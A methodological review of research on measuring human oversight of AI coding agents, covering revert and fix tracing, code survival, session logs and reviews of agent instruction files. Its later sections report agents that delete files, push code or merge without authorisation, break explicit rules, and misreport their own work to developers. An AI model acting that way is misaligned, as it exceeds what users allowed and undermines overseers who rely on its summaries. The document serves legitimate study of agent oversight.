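Public records don't show when a developer first opened Cursor, so He et al. dated adoption from the first commit that touched a .cursorrules file or a .cursor folder. This method works across thousands of projects.

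But the recorded adoption date will be too late if a team used Cursor before committing the file. Suppose human review coverage falls from 80% to 70% when a team starts using Cursor in January, but nobody commits the file until April. Average coverage is 75% over the six months before April and 70% over the six months after, so the estimated fall is only half the true one. An event study would show coverage dropping three months before the recorded adoption date, which a researcher could mistake for a failure of parallel trends.

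When a study identifies adopters by their AI configuration files, projects that use agents without committing such a file can end up in the comparison group. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) re-examined repositories from *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), which dates adoption by the first detected agent pull request. Of the 509 adopting repositories it could still trace, 236 (46%) had no AI configuration file, so a rule based on those files would have missed them.

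A repository can also contain a Cursor file but see little use of the tool, because one contributor may have tried it and abandoned it. The estimates therefore describe the effect of visible adoption, averaged over heavy use, light use and none. To check this, He and colleagues kept only the repositories where people who had edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits. The increases in warnings and complexity were larger in these repositories, as expected if Cursor caused them.

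Even private logs don't date adoption perfectly. At the company, 87 of the 451 adopters had opened a pull request labelled as AI-written before their first month of logged AI use. When the researchers used both the logs and the labels to date adoption, the baseline estimate rose from +0.354 to +0.410.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, deals with hidden AI use differently. It compares each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when private use was less widespread. This keeps many hidden users out of the comparison group, but it can't rule out the effects of changes that happened only in the later year. If automated reviewers spread during that year, this would be a serious drawback for a study of review.

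### Open-source studies that measure review

Automated review reached public projects at different times, so researchers can use them to study its effect, which was impossible to isolate at the company. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, followed maintainers of Python projects from March 2024 to February 2026. GitHub's Copilot reviewer had taken part in reviews with 689 of the maintainers, and the other 1,902 were the comparison group.

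The researchers used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method and found that maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests after adoption, with about 14% more review comments on each. These percentages apply to the counts plus one, because the researchers added one before taking logs to keep months with zeros. The results suggest that the AI reviewer didn't reduce maintainers' workload.

However, the study dates adoption by the first Copilot review on a pull request that the maintainer handled. Maintainers who handle many pull requests in a month are more likely to encounter Copilot that month, so they can be counted as adopters just because they were busy. The researchers excluded each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed pull request, which only partly fixes the problem. The number of pull requests from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, and this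 way of dating adoption could partly explain that pattern.

The 14% may also include Copilot's own comments, since the outcome counts review comments per pull request without specifying who wrote them. Maintainers can also review more pull requests while the share of pull requests that receives human review falls, as happened at the company. The study is more about AI that reviews code than AI that writes it, because coding agents' accounts opened only 1.7% of the pull requests.

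An earlier study, *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025), used the launch of Copilot's limited preview in June 2021 as its start date, rather than dates that developers chose. Copilot was then a code-completion tool that officially supported five programming languages. The study compared 1,186 contributors to Microsoft's open-source projects who worked in those languages with 513 who worked in others. After the launch, the most active contributors reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits.

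But the researchers couldn't see who had used Copilot. Anything else that affected Python or JavaScript projects differently from C or Java projects that year could also have contributed to the result.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) offers another way to deal with self-chosen adoption dates. It studies employment using the timing of each firm's first scheduled GitHub contract review after Copilot's launch, which prompted some firms to adopt the tool. Applying this method to code review would require the contract review to affect code review only through Copilot. That would be doubtful if firms also bought an automated reviewer during the contract review.

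Older automation can change review as well. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, used configuration files to find when six large projects adopted GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other tasks automatically. Discussion of test code fell sharply afterwards, although the projects differed considerably. The projects adopted the service between 2019 and 2023, so coding agents are unlikely to explain the drop. If a project introduces agents and new automated checks in the same month, *β* will combine their effects.

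### Checks for a study of adoption

A study that compares people or projects before and after adoption should make at least these checks:

- Repeat the analysis with a placebo date, when nothing relevant happened. At the company, an invented model release in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real releases when the researchers simply compared all developers before and after it.
- Keep a constant panel, meaning the same people or projects throughout. The 246 company developers who were active in both early 2025 and April 2026 increased their output 2.15 times, compared with 2.09 times for all active developers, so staff turnover doesn't explain the rise. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) uses a 13-month window for each repository: six months before adoption, the adoption month and six months after.
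- Report how many never-adopters remain in each month, look for signs that they used AI, and repeat the analysis without them where the model allows it. Dropping them from the company's baseline model changed the estimate only from +0.354 to +0.369.
- Report human coverage, automated coverage, written comments, silent approvals and load per reviewer separately. At the company, a measure that counted any review would have stayed at 84% or higher even as human coverage fell to 68%.

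## Reverts, later fixes and issue reports as signs of what review missed

The studies so far measure how much people review, which doesn't show whether the review worked. Some evidence of whether it worked appears only after the merge, when somebody reverts the change, fixes it or reports a fault. Public records contain no better evidence of what reviewers missed. But somebody has to notice a fault before any of these events can happen, and people examine some code more closely than other code.

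### Finding reverts

Reverts made with standard tools are the easiest to find. Git's revert command creates a commit whose title is "Revert" followed by the original title, and adds a line to the message with the original commit's identifier. Searching for this wording produces few false matches and identifies the reverted commit. But developers can edit the message, and the wording may disappear if a maintainer squashes the revert with other work.

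GitHub also has a button that opens a new pull request to undo a merged one, and the new pull request's description refers to the original. Searching for these pull requests finds reverts even if their commit messages have changed, but it misses reverts made directly on the main branch. A revert pull request counts only if it was merged.

A third method compares file contents instead of the wording. Git gives every version of a file an identifier calculated from its contents. If the identifier is A before a change, B after it and A again a week later, somebody has restored the file exactly. This catches unlabelled reverts, but it fails if anyone has changed another line of the file in the meantime. Comparing single lines also finds partial reverts, but it wrongly picks up many lines that developers removed for unrelated reasons.

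All three methods miss silent rewrites, in which a developer replaces faulty code with new code and calls the change an improvement. They also miss features that somebody switches off in a settings file. Some reverts undo good code, for example because a release was postponed.

For each merged pull request in AIDev's curated subset, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) took the file that the pull request had changed most and searched the next 90 days of commits to that file for revert-style messages.

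| Who wrote the pull request | Merged pull requests | Flagged as reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. The pooled figure for all agents is about 7.7%, which makes their work look safer than people's, but the figure is 13.0% without Codex.

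These rates are probably too high for every group. The paper describes no check that the revert undid the pull request itself, so in a frequently edited file, a revert of some other change could be counted against it. The comparison between agents and people is also uneven, because all the human pull requests come from 810 repositories that supplied only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests.

The World of Code census by Khosravani and Mockus gives much lower rates, partly because it counts commits instead of pull requests. It reports that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects, which makes Claude Code's rate 32% lower. Aider's rate was even lower (0.17%, against 0.90% for human commits), while OpenHands had a higher rate than humans (1.38% against 1.03%). The paper doesn't say how it identified reverts, so it is hard to know which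 kinds it missed.

### What goes into a revert rate

Even a perfect count of reverts would not measure how often changes are faulty. Ignoring reverts of good code,

revert rate = share of changes with a defect × chance that somebody notices it × chance that they revert it instead of repairing it

Suppose that 10% of the changes in one project have a defect, and people notice and revert 20% of those. In another project, 4% have a defect, and people notice and revert 50%. Both projects have a revert rate of 2%. But the first project is left with 8 unreverted defective changes for every 100 changes made, compared with 2 in the second.

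The same arithmetic applies to the census. If developers revert a quarter of faulty human commits, a revert rate of 1.6% implies that 6.4% of human commits are faulty. Claude Code's 1.1% revert rate could mean that 4.4% of its commits are faulty and developers revert a quarter of those too, or that 6.4% are faulty and developers revert 17% of those.

The last factor may well differ between agents' and people's changes. When an agent can produce a repair in minutes, a team has less reason to undo the original change. If a team used to revert half of the changes it found to be faulty, and now reverts a quarter and repairs the rest, its revert rate halves even if the code hasn't improved.

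The revert rate alone is a poor measure of oversight, because careful review before merging lowers it by removing defects, while careful monitoring afterwards raises it by finding more of the defects that remain. If review coverage falls and the revert rate stays flat, the missing reviews may have been unnecessary, or people may have stopped checking for defects both before and after merging.

### Tracing a fix back to its cause

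Counting later fixes as well as reverts catches more faults, but a researcher then has to work out which earlier change caused each fault. The usual method is called SZZ, after the initials of its three inventors. It first finds a bug fix, usually from words in the commit message or a link to a bug report. It then uses Git's "blame" command to find the commits that last changed the lines the fix removed or altered, and treats those commits as the suspected causes.

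Whoever last changed a line didn't necessarily introduce the fault. Suppose an agent writes a wrong formula in March, a person re-indents the line in April and somebody corrects the formula in May. SZZ will attribute the fault to the person. It will also attribute a person's old mistake to an agent that only reformatted the line. If a fix only adds code, such as a missing check, there is no old line to trace.

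*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects published error rates for these steps. In one widely cited study, 36% of the commits labelled as bug fixes by keyword were not bug fixes. Line-level blame identified the right commit in 75% to 91% of cases. Up to 15% of bug fixes also contained unrelated changes, and SZZ would trace those lines too. If 64% of the commits labelled as fixes are real fixes and blame is right 83% of the time, only about 53% of the links will be correct.

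Khosravani and Mockus used a cruder version, in which they checked who had made the previous commit to the same file before each human bug fix. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. They tested this method against line-level blame on 357 cases, and the two agreed on whether an AI or a person was responsible in 99% of them. However, line-level blame attributed only 1.1% of the cases to an AI, so always answering "a person" would have agreed just as often. The measure also leaves out every fault that an agent fixed. The researchers call it their weakest evidence on quality.

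Reading possible fixes is more reliable than only counting them. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and edited at least one of the same files within 30 days. They found a possible fix for 22.9% of agents' merged pull requests. A language model then judged whether each possible fix repaired the specific earlier change, and a human check confirmed 90% of the fixes it accepted. Only 4.5% of the agents' pull requests had a verified fix, so about four in five of those with a possible fix had no verified fix.

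Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of people's had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Of the fixes to agents' pull requests, 69.6% came from the same agent that wrote the original.

Both results may depend on the researchers' choice to search for fixes among the pull requests in AIDev, which lists only 6,618 by humans. Gao and colleagues found 174,567 human pull requests in the repositories of AIDev's curated subset, so most fixes written by people are probably missing. People wrote 89% of the fixes that the study found for human changes, so it probably missed a larger share of the fixes to human changes than to agents' changes. That would make agents look worse by comparison, and also make them seem to fix their own code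 more often than they do. Using full project histories, Rahman and colleagues found that agents made 25.5% of the follow-up pull requests to Devin's code within 30 days, and 13.3% of those to other agents' code, but they counted every kind of follow-up, not just fixes.

### Equal time to fail

Newer changes have had less time to fail, and agents' changes in most datasets are newer than people's because agent use has grown quickly. Suppose a dataset ends on 31 December and contains 1,000 human changes from June and 1,000 agent changes from 1 December. Developers will eventually revert 20 changes in each group, half of them within 30 days. The data will show 20 reverts of human changes and 10 of agent changes, so the agents' work will look twice as safe.

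The simplest remedy is to follow every change for the same number of days and drop those merged too late for full follow-up. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a 30-day window, which excluded 67 of Claude Code's 130 merged pull requests because most of its work was recent.

Survival analysis keeps the recent changes and uses whatever follow-up they have. Suppose that developers modify 10 of 100 lines in the first month. The data then end for 40 of the other 90 lines, and developers modify 5 of the remaining 50 in the second month. A simple count says that 85% of the lines survived. The Kaplan-Meier method multiplies the monthly survival rates among the lines still under observation:

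(1 − 10/100) × (1 − 5/50) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

Statisticians call the 40 lines "censored". The calculation assumes that they would have had the same outcomes as the 50 that remained. That assumption may be wrong if the newest code came from a better agent.

Neither remedy helps if the later records are incomplete. Khosravani and Mockus report that between 15% and 46% of commits after their study windows were missing from World of Code, and some of these will be reverts and fixes. They argue that the loss affects agents' and people's commits alike, because they compared the two within the same projects and periods. But if Claude Code's commits cluster towards the end of a period, more of their reverts will be missing.

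### Will agents' code survive?

GitClear, a software analytics company, reported in 2024 that developers were revising a growing share of new lines within two weeks as AI assistants spread. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested whether agents' code is "disposable" in this sense. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev repositories until 31 December 2025, so they tracked every line for at least five months. They excluded third-party code and generated files, because regenerating a file changes all its lines at once.

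A line "survived" until a later commit changed or deleted it, for whatever reason. The researchers compared agents' and people's lines with a Cox model:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁ · agent + *β*₂ · log(1 + lines added) + *β*₃ · log(1 + files changed))

Here *h*(*t*) is the rate at which developers modify surviving lines *t* days after the merge. Each repository has its own baseline rate *h*₀(*t*), so the model compares agents' lines only with human lines in the same repository. A hazard ratio e^*β*₁ of 0.83 means that, at any given time after the merge, developers modified agents' surviving lines at a 17% lower rate than human lines.

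| Lines compared with human lines | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All agents | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 0.76 (0.65–0.87) |
| Devin | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |
| All agents, first 14 days | 1.01 (0.83–1.23) |
| All agents, after 90 days | 0.65 (0.53–0.80) |
| All agents, each line weighted equally | 0.91 (0.69–1.20) |
| All agents, merged since 16 May 2025 | 0.70 (0.57–0.84) |
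| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, same merge month | 0.96 (0.74–1.24) |

By the end of 2025, developers had modified 28.0% of the lines agents wrote and 34.5% of those people wrote. The main analysis gives each pull request equal weight, so a few very large ones don't dominate the result. When each line has equal weight, the difference is no longer significant.

The researchers call the four agents in the second row "supervised assistants". The name describes how developers typically use those products, but the study didn't measure how closely anyone supervised them. Copilot and Codex supplied 980 of the group's 1,055 pull requests, so the result is weak evidence about Cursor or Claude Code.

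The last row gives the strongest reason to doubt the headline result. The four agents' pull requests had a median merge date of 18 June, compared with 9 April for people's. The headline difference almost disappears when the comparison is limited to pull requests from the same repository and month. But few repository-months contained pull requests from both agents and people, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real advantage.

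Other checks changed the result less. An audit of 325 agent pull requests found that the agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, and excluding the pull requests that the audit attributed to people left the result much the same. Adjusting for how often developers had recently changed each file moved the ratio from 0.83 to 0.88, so about a quarter of the difference came from which files the agents worked on.

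The researchers also looked at why developers modified the lines. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' code and 32.5% of those that modified people's, a small difference that could be due to chance. Sorting commits by keyword can easily go wrong. When the researchers let keywords match parts of words, "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add, and security and testing work appeared far more common for agents' code.

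Finally, the researchers tried to predict which of the files that agents had changed would be modified again later. A file's size and recent history predicted this better than the words in its code. Given one file that developers later modified and one that they didn't, the model based on size and history would rank the modified one as more likely to change about 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the model based on code. A maintainer deciding which files to review more closely could therefore start with large files that change often.

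The follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reports 88 analyses using different combinations of reasonable choices, 44 for Devin and 44 for the other four agents. The other agents' code lasted significantly longer than people's in 24 analyses and less long in one. For Devin, 40 analyses showed no significant difference. One pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, so the choice of weights greatly affected the results. Treating lines from the same repository as independent made the confidence intervals about 50 times too narrow and produced many false findings against Devin.

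### Studies that find more rework

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, reached the opposite conclusion. They sampled 1,560 commits from people and from each of five agents, all in pull requests opened between June and August 2025 and later merged, and checked the code after three days, one week and three weeks. All the added lines survived more often in human commits than in any agent's, and agents' commits had higher rates of later change and deletion.

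The differences in survival were small, with Cliff's δ ranging from −0.05 to −0.14. Cliff's δ is the chance that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, minus the chance that it scores lower, so 0 would mean no difference.

Some of this rework may show that review succeeded. The study measures survival from the agent's first substantive commit, before review, instead of from the merge. If a reviewer asks for a correction the next day and the agent makes it, the original lines may count as not having survived. Agents whose users correct them in public would then look worse than agents whose users correct them privately. The study also didn't compare code within the same repositories. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, Claude Code's and Devin's lines again survived less often than people's. When they compared code within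 repositories, only Copilot's lines differed significantly from people's, and they lasted longer.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and separated repairs from other changes. Developers changed or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as people's (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), but agents' lines had more corrective changes (1.49, 1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The estimate for reverts (1.42, 0.57 to 3.54) is too uncertain to show whether agents' lines were reverted more or less often than people's.

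This is the best evidence here that agents' code needs more repair, but it depends on how the researchers identified repairs. Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison on their data and got a ratio of 0.68 with keyword-based labels and 1.37 with labels from language models, neither of which was statistically significant.

Xia and Miller also found that for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a project's pull requests merged without review, developers changed agents' lines about 6% faster relative to people's lines. We would expect this if review prevents later work. But the result is only just statistically significant, and it counts every kind of change, so some of the extra changes could be new features. Projects that skip review may also be younger and change everything more often.

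### How these results can all be true

| Study | What it counts | Follow-up | Agents' code compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted commits | Varies | Fewer for Claude Code and Aider, more for OpenHands |
| Kraishan | Revert messages on the main file | 90 days | Fewer for Codex, more for Devin |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes | 30 days | More |
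| Popescu and colleagues | Any change to added lines | Up to 3 weeks | Slightly more |
| Rahman and colleagues | Any change to added lines | At least 5 months | Fewer or no different |
| Xia and Miller | Any change, and repairs separately | Up to 13 months | Similar overall, more repairs |

These studies count different events, whose rates can move in opposite directions. In Xia and Miller's data, lines written by agents had more bug fixes but fewer formatting and release changes, which helps explain why the overall rates were similar.

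Results can also depend on how long a study follows the code, because code could need more corrections in its first weeks and less rewriting afterwards. In *Will It Survive?*, lines written by agents had no advantage in the first two weeks but a large one after three months. A three-week study of the same code would have missed that advantage.

Agents also get different work from people. Test files contained 35.6% of the lines written by the four agents in the supervised group and 24.1% of the lines written by people, and developers modify test code less often than other code. In the census, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits mentioned a bug fix, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. This suggests that developers use Claude Code more for repairs, not that it caused more bugs. A small repair may be less likely to be reverted than a new feature, which could explain part of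 Claude Code's low revert rate.

The type of project affects how many people will find a fault. In Popescu and colleagues' full sample, 75.3% of Codex's pull requests were in repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of pull requests by people. Users of a popular library may report a serious fault within hours, but the same fault in an abandoned weekend project may stay there forever, and every study in the table would count that code as stable.

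Automatic scanners partly avoid this problem, because they check code whether or not anybody uses it or notices a fault. Xia and Miller ran a security scanner on the code before and after every commit. Per line of source code, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as people's and 1.51 times as many severe ones. However, scanners raise false alarms and recognize only certain kinds of fault.

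### What issue trackers add

An issue often describes harm that commit history doesn't show, such as lost data or a failed payment, but it rarely identifies the change that caused the harm. When a developer writes "Fixes #123" in a pull request, GitHub links issue 123 to the repair. The researcher still has to trace the repair to the original change, which is subject to all the errors of SZZ. If 60% of repairs link to an issue and tracing succeeds for 70% of those, the study will connect only 42% of the repaired faults to both a report and a cause.

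Occasionally a comment names the cause, for example "broken since #98". These links are worth collecting by hand, especially if the developer found the cause by testing earlier versions one at a time. However, they are too rare and depend too much on a project's habits to be used for comparing agents with people.

How often pull requests link to issues also differs by author. Popescu and colleagues found linked issues in about half of Copilot's pull requests but about 8% of people's. A study that finds repairs through issue links would therefore find a far larger share of Copilot's repairs than of people's.

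Discussions of vulnerabilities need even more care, because a mention of a security problem may describe a fault, a repair or a precaution. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 1,293 security-related pull requests among the 33,596 in AIDev's curated subset. In these, agents most often added tests, documentation, safer settings or better error handling. Projects merged these pull requests less often than others and took longer to review them, so more security discussion can mean that reviewers were being careful.

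In *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests*, Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026) plan to search for official vulnerability numbers and for comments that describe a problem in ordinary words, such as "unauthorized access", which a search for the numbers alone would miss. They will then scan the code before and after each change to see whether it introduced a vulnerability, fixed one or did neither. They have not yet published results.

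Some agents have public issue trackers where users report faults in the agent. Researchers can search these for actions that a user didn't authorise, such as deleting files or pushing code after being told only to make a plan. A detailed report can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. For each report, researchers should record what the user asked for, which permissions the user had granted, which version of the agent was running and whether the report includes a session log. Without those details, researchers often can't tell whether the agent ignored a limit or the user forgot granting permission.

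The number of reports can't give a rate, because

reports = sessions × chance of an unauthorised action × chance that the user notices and reports it

Suppose one agent's tracker contains 300 genuine reports from 6 million sessions, and another's contains 100 from 1 million sessions. The first agent has three times as many reports but half the reporting rate, at 50 per million sessions compared with 100. Public trackers don't include the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate these rates.

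Even with that count, users can report only what they notice. The team at Bashi AI discovered its agent's two unauthorised merges only through a routine query. A vendor could get closer to a true rate by randomly sampling sessions, with users' consent, and checking each agent's actions against its instructions and permissions.

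## Oversight before a pull request is opened

Some developers publish their session logs. These contain the developer's prompts and the agent's replies and actions, so they can show corrections made before a pull request existed. Dhanorkar and colleagues described four forms of oversight work, and three of them (control in advance, joint planning and monitoring) mostly happen at this stage.

### What people do before and during a run

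Russo found instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in 53.5% of repositories. Some projects also publish a permission file, which lists commands the agent may run without asking.

For other actions, the agent may show a permission prompt and wait for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic suspects that many people approve prompts out of habit. The two figures alone don't show this, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands, while a plan contains choices that people can reasonably dispute. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing prompts with an automated check.

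People seem to exercise the most control over plans. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model classified the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it.

When a prompt appears, people look at different parts of it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 31.8% of participants checked which file the request named, and 25.2% focused on the command or title. However, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips prompts, and The Decoder reports that experienced users give the agent more autonomy than new ones. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default on several plans. Any study of approvals that spans that date has a break in its data, as GitHub's event stream does in October 2025.

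People can also interrupt a run. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Fewer developers (34%) mentioned a risky or destructive command.

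| Activity | Where it may leave a public record | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Instruction files and their history; prompts in session logs | Personal settings |
| Plans | Session logs | Plans the developer made elsewhere |
| Permission prompts | Published permission files | Most individual approvals and refusals |
| Interruptions | Session logs | The reason, if the person doesn't give one |
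| Corrections | Later prompts; comments that start a new cloud run | Silent edits, unless a tool tracks who wrote each line |

### SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users in 707 public repositories, collected between January and September 2026. The sessions contain more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million agent actions. Developers opted in by installing Entire, an open-source tool that saves session logs and links them to commits, and by pushing those logs to a public branch. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and 16% came from Entire's own repository.

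In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns (a turn is one prompt and the agent's response to it). That is low compared with the 57% who say they watch and intervene, but the median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, which left little time to interrupt. Interruptions often came before the agent had changed any code. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although this made up only 0.1% of all actions.

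Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns by redirecting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

The 45.7% is a rough figure. A language model labelled the prompts, and in a test on 100 of them it agreed with people 79% of the time about whether a prompt was pushback. If it was equally accurate on the rest, the true share could be from about 25% to 67%, depending on whether it overcounted or undercounted pushback. The definition also includes prompts from users who changed their minds, so pushback doesn't always mean the agent did something wrong.

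The agents wrote lines of code, 59.4% of which ended up in a commit. People left out 29.8%, and either they or the agents rewrote the rest. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form.

People kept more of the code when they wrote almost none themselves. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when both contributed. As the researchers say, this could mean better code or less scrutiny. Pushback was about equally common in both kinds of session. Yet vibe-coded commits introduced 3.2 times as many security warnings per line as jointly written ones, so frequent correction is no guarantee that people catch this type of fault. (A third of all the warnings came from a single rule about automated workflows.)

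The biggest gap in SWE-chat is work that people rejected completely. If a developer throws away everything the agent did, there is no commit and the log never reaches the dataset. If a fifth of all agent-written lines came from such sessions, the share people kept would be 0.8 × 59.4%, or about 48%.

Comparisons over time are also risky. The first release, in April 2026, covered 205 repositories, and the share of code kept was 44.3%. The rise to 59.4% may reflect better agents, but the mix of repositories and agents also changed. According to Entire, repositories that enable the tool with version 0.10.0 or later do not store logs on the branch that SWE-chat's collection script reads by default. Unless the script changes, future releases will miss these newer users, and fewer developers may appear to be joining.

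### How agents fail their users

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat's first release, so the two studies aren't independent. The other 14,789 came from developers who had exported their chats with a tool called SpecStory and committed the files to a public repository.

The study defines misalignment as a breakdown in which the agent departs from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer makes this visible by correcting the agent or objecting. In one case, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format, and the developer replied that the whole presentation should be landscape.

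A language model read each session and proposed 29,896 such episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the model discarded episodes that the quotations didn't support, including many where it had criticised the agent but the developer hadn't, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. The model then labelled each episode's form, cause, harm and resolution. Its labels matched the experts' 82% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for the severity of harm.

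There were 13.2 episodes per 100 user turns in code editors and 5.1 on the command line. Most of the command-line sessions came from the first release of SWE-chat, which reported a much higher figure, with pushback in 41% of turns. The two figures aren't directly comparable because one episode can include several corrections, and a developer who simply changes their mind doesn't count as an episode. Anyone citing a rate of "correction" from session logs therefore needs to specify whether it counts episodes or turns with pushback.

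The most common problem was the agent breaking an explicit rule (38.3% of episodes), followed by misreading what the developer wanted (27.0%), misreporting its own work (22.6%) and writing faulty code (17.8%). An episode could have more than one label. Misreporting matters particularly for oversight because developers who are short of time rely on the agent's summary. Misreporting and broken rules each made up a growing share of episodes over time, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so neither problem necessarily became more frequent.

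In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as the deletion of uncommitted work.

The study counted an episode only if the developer noticed the problem. The logs showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes (9.3%). In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety depends on developers' oversight. They may well be right, but the definition of an episode makes such a result likely. It excludes mistakes that the agent repairs before the developer comments, as well as mistakes that nobody ever notices. The study is good evidence of what developers object to, but it can't measure what share of problems they catch.

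### AgentLogs and the link to a pull request

Cloud agents run on GitHub's servers instead of the developer's machine, and anyone can open their logs on public repositories. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 363,624 tasks from 40,565 repositories with at least ten stars, covering May 2025 to September 2026, without needing developers to opt in. The tasks comprise 635,886 sessions, but a "session" here is one run of the agent, which is closer to a turn in SWE-chat.

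Each log contains the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, every action with its input and result, and the amount of text the model processed. The session record adds the user, the event that started the run and, in about three quarters of cases, the model. The data include failed runs and runs whose pull request was never merged, which avoids SWE-chat's main gap.

The events that started sessions show how much correction happens in public. In about 44% of sessions, somebody was responding to an existing pull request. Comments that mentioned the agent on a pull request started 29.5% of sessions, reviews started 12.8%, and requests to fix review feedback started 1.6%. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) uses a similar measure and counts each comment addressed to @copilot as a human intervention. This count misses people who fix the code by hand or send the agent a prompt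 from another page.

Between 24 November and 8 December 2025, 35,080 of 54,299 sessions were requests for an AI code review, which GitHub seems to have recorded as agent sessions only briefly. Including them in session counts would create an artificial spike in agent use.

There are several ways to get from a pull request to its logs:

- In AgentLogs, tasks and sessions carry the identifier of their pull request, so a researcher can join the tables directly.
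- Copilot's commits include a line beginning "Agent-Logs-Url" that links to the session log, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced in March. They also name the person who gave the task as co-author, which identifies the launcher.
- Entire adds an "Entire-Checkpoint" line to the commit message. The researcher looks up that checkpoint to find the session, then asks the GitHub API which pull request contains the commit.
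- SpecStory's files have timestamps, so a researcher can try to match them to commits by time and by the files discussed. This is probably the least reliable method.

Methods that rely on commit messages should use the commits listed in the pull request, because a squash merge can remove lines from those messages on the main branch. Even then, one session may contribute to several commits, and one commit may draw on several sessions. Baumann and colleagues could match only 47.7% of sessions unambiguously to committed lines. AgentLogs doesn't include commits or tie individual comments to the sessions they started, so matching them takes extra work. Copilot accounts for 98.8% of its recorded runs.

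### Reviewing the rules given to an agent

An error in an instruction file can affect every later run, so reviewing the file is a form of oversight. At Langfuse, for example, a reviewer noticed that a proposed rule would let Claude display any file, including files containing passwords.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in 2,246 popular repositories. They first checked whether anyone other than the pull request's author had commented on the instruction file itself, then whether a comment raised a real concern about it.

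| What happened to the instruction file | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effective review of the pull request | 721 | 25.1% |
| Review of other files only | 949 | 33.1% |
| Comments on the file, but no real concern | 408 | 14.2% |
| At least one real concern | 792 | 27.6% |

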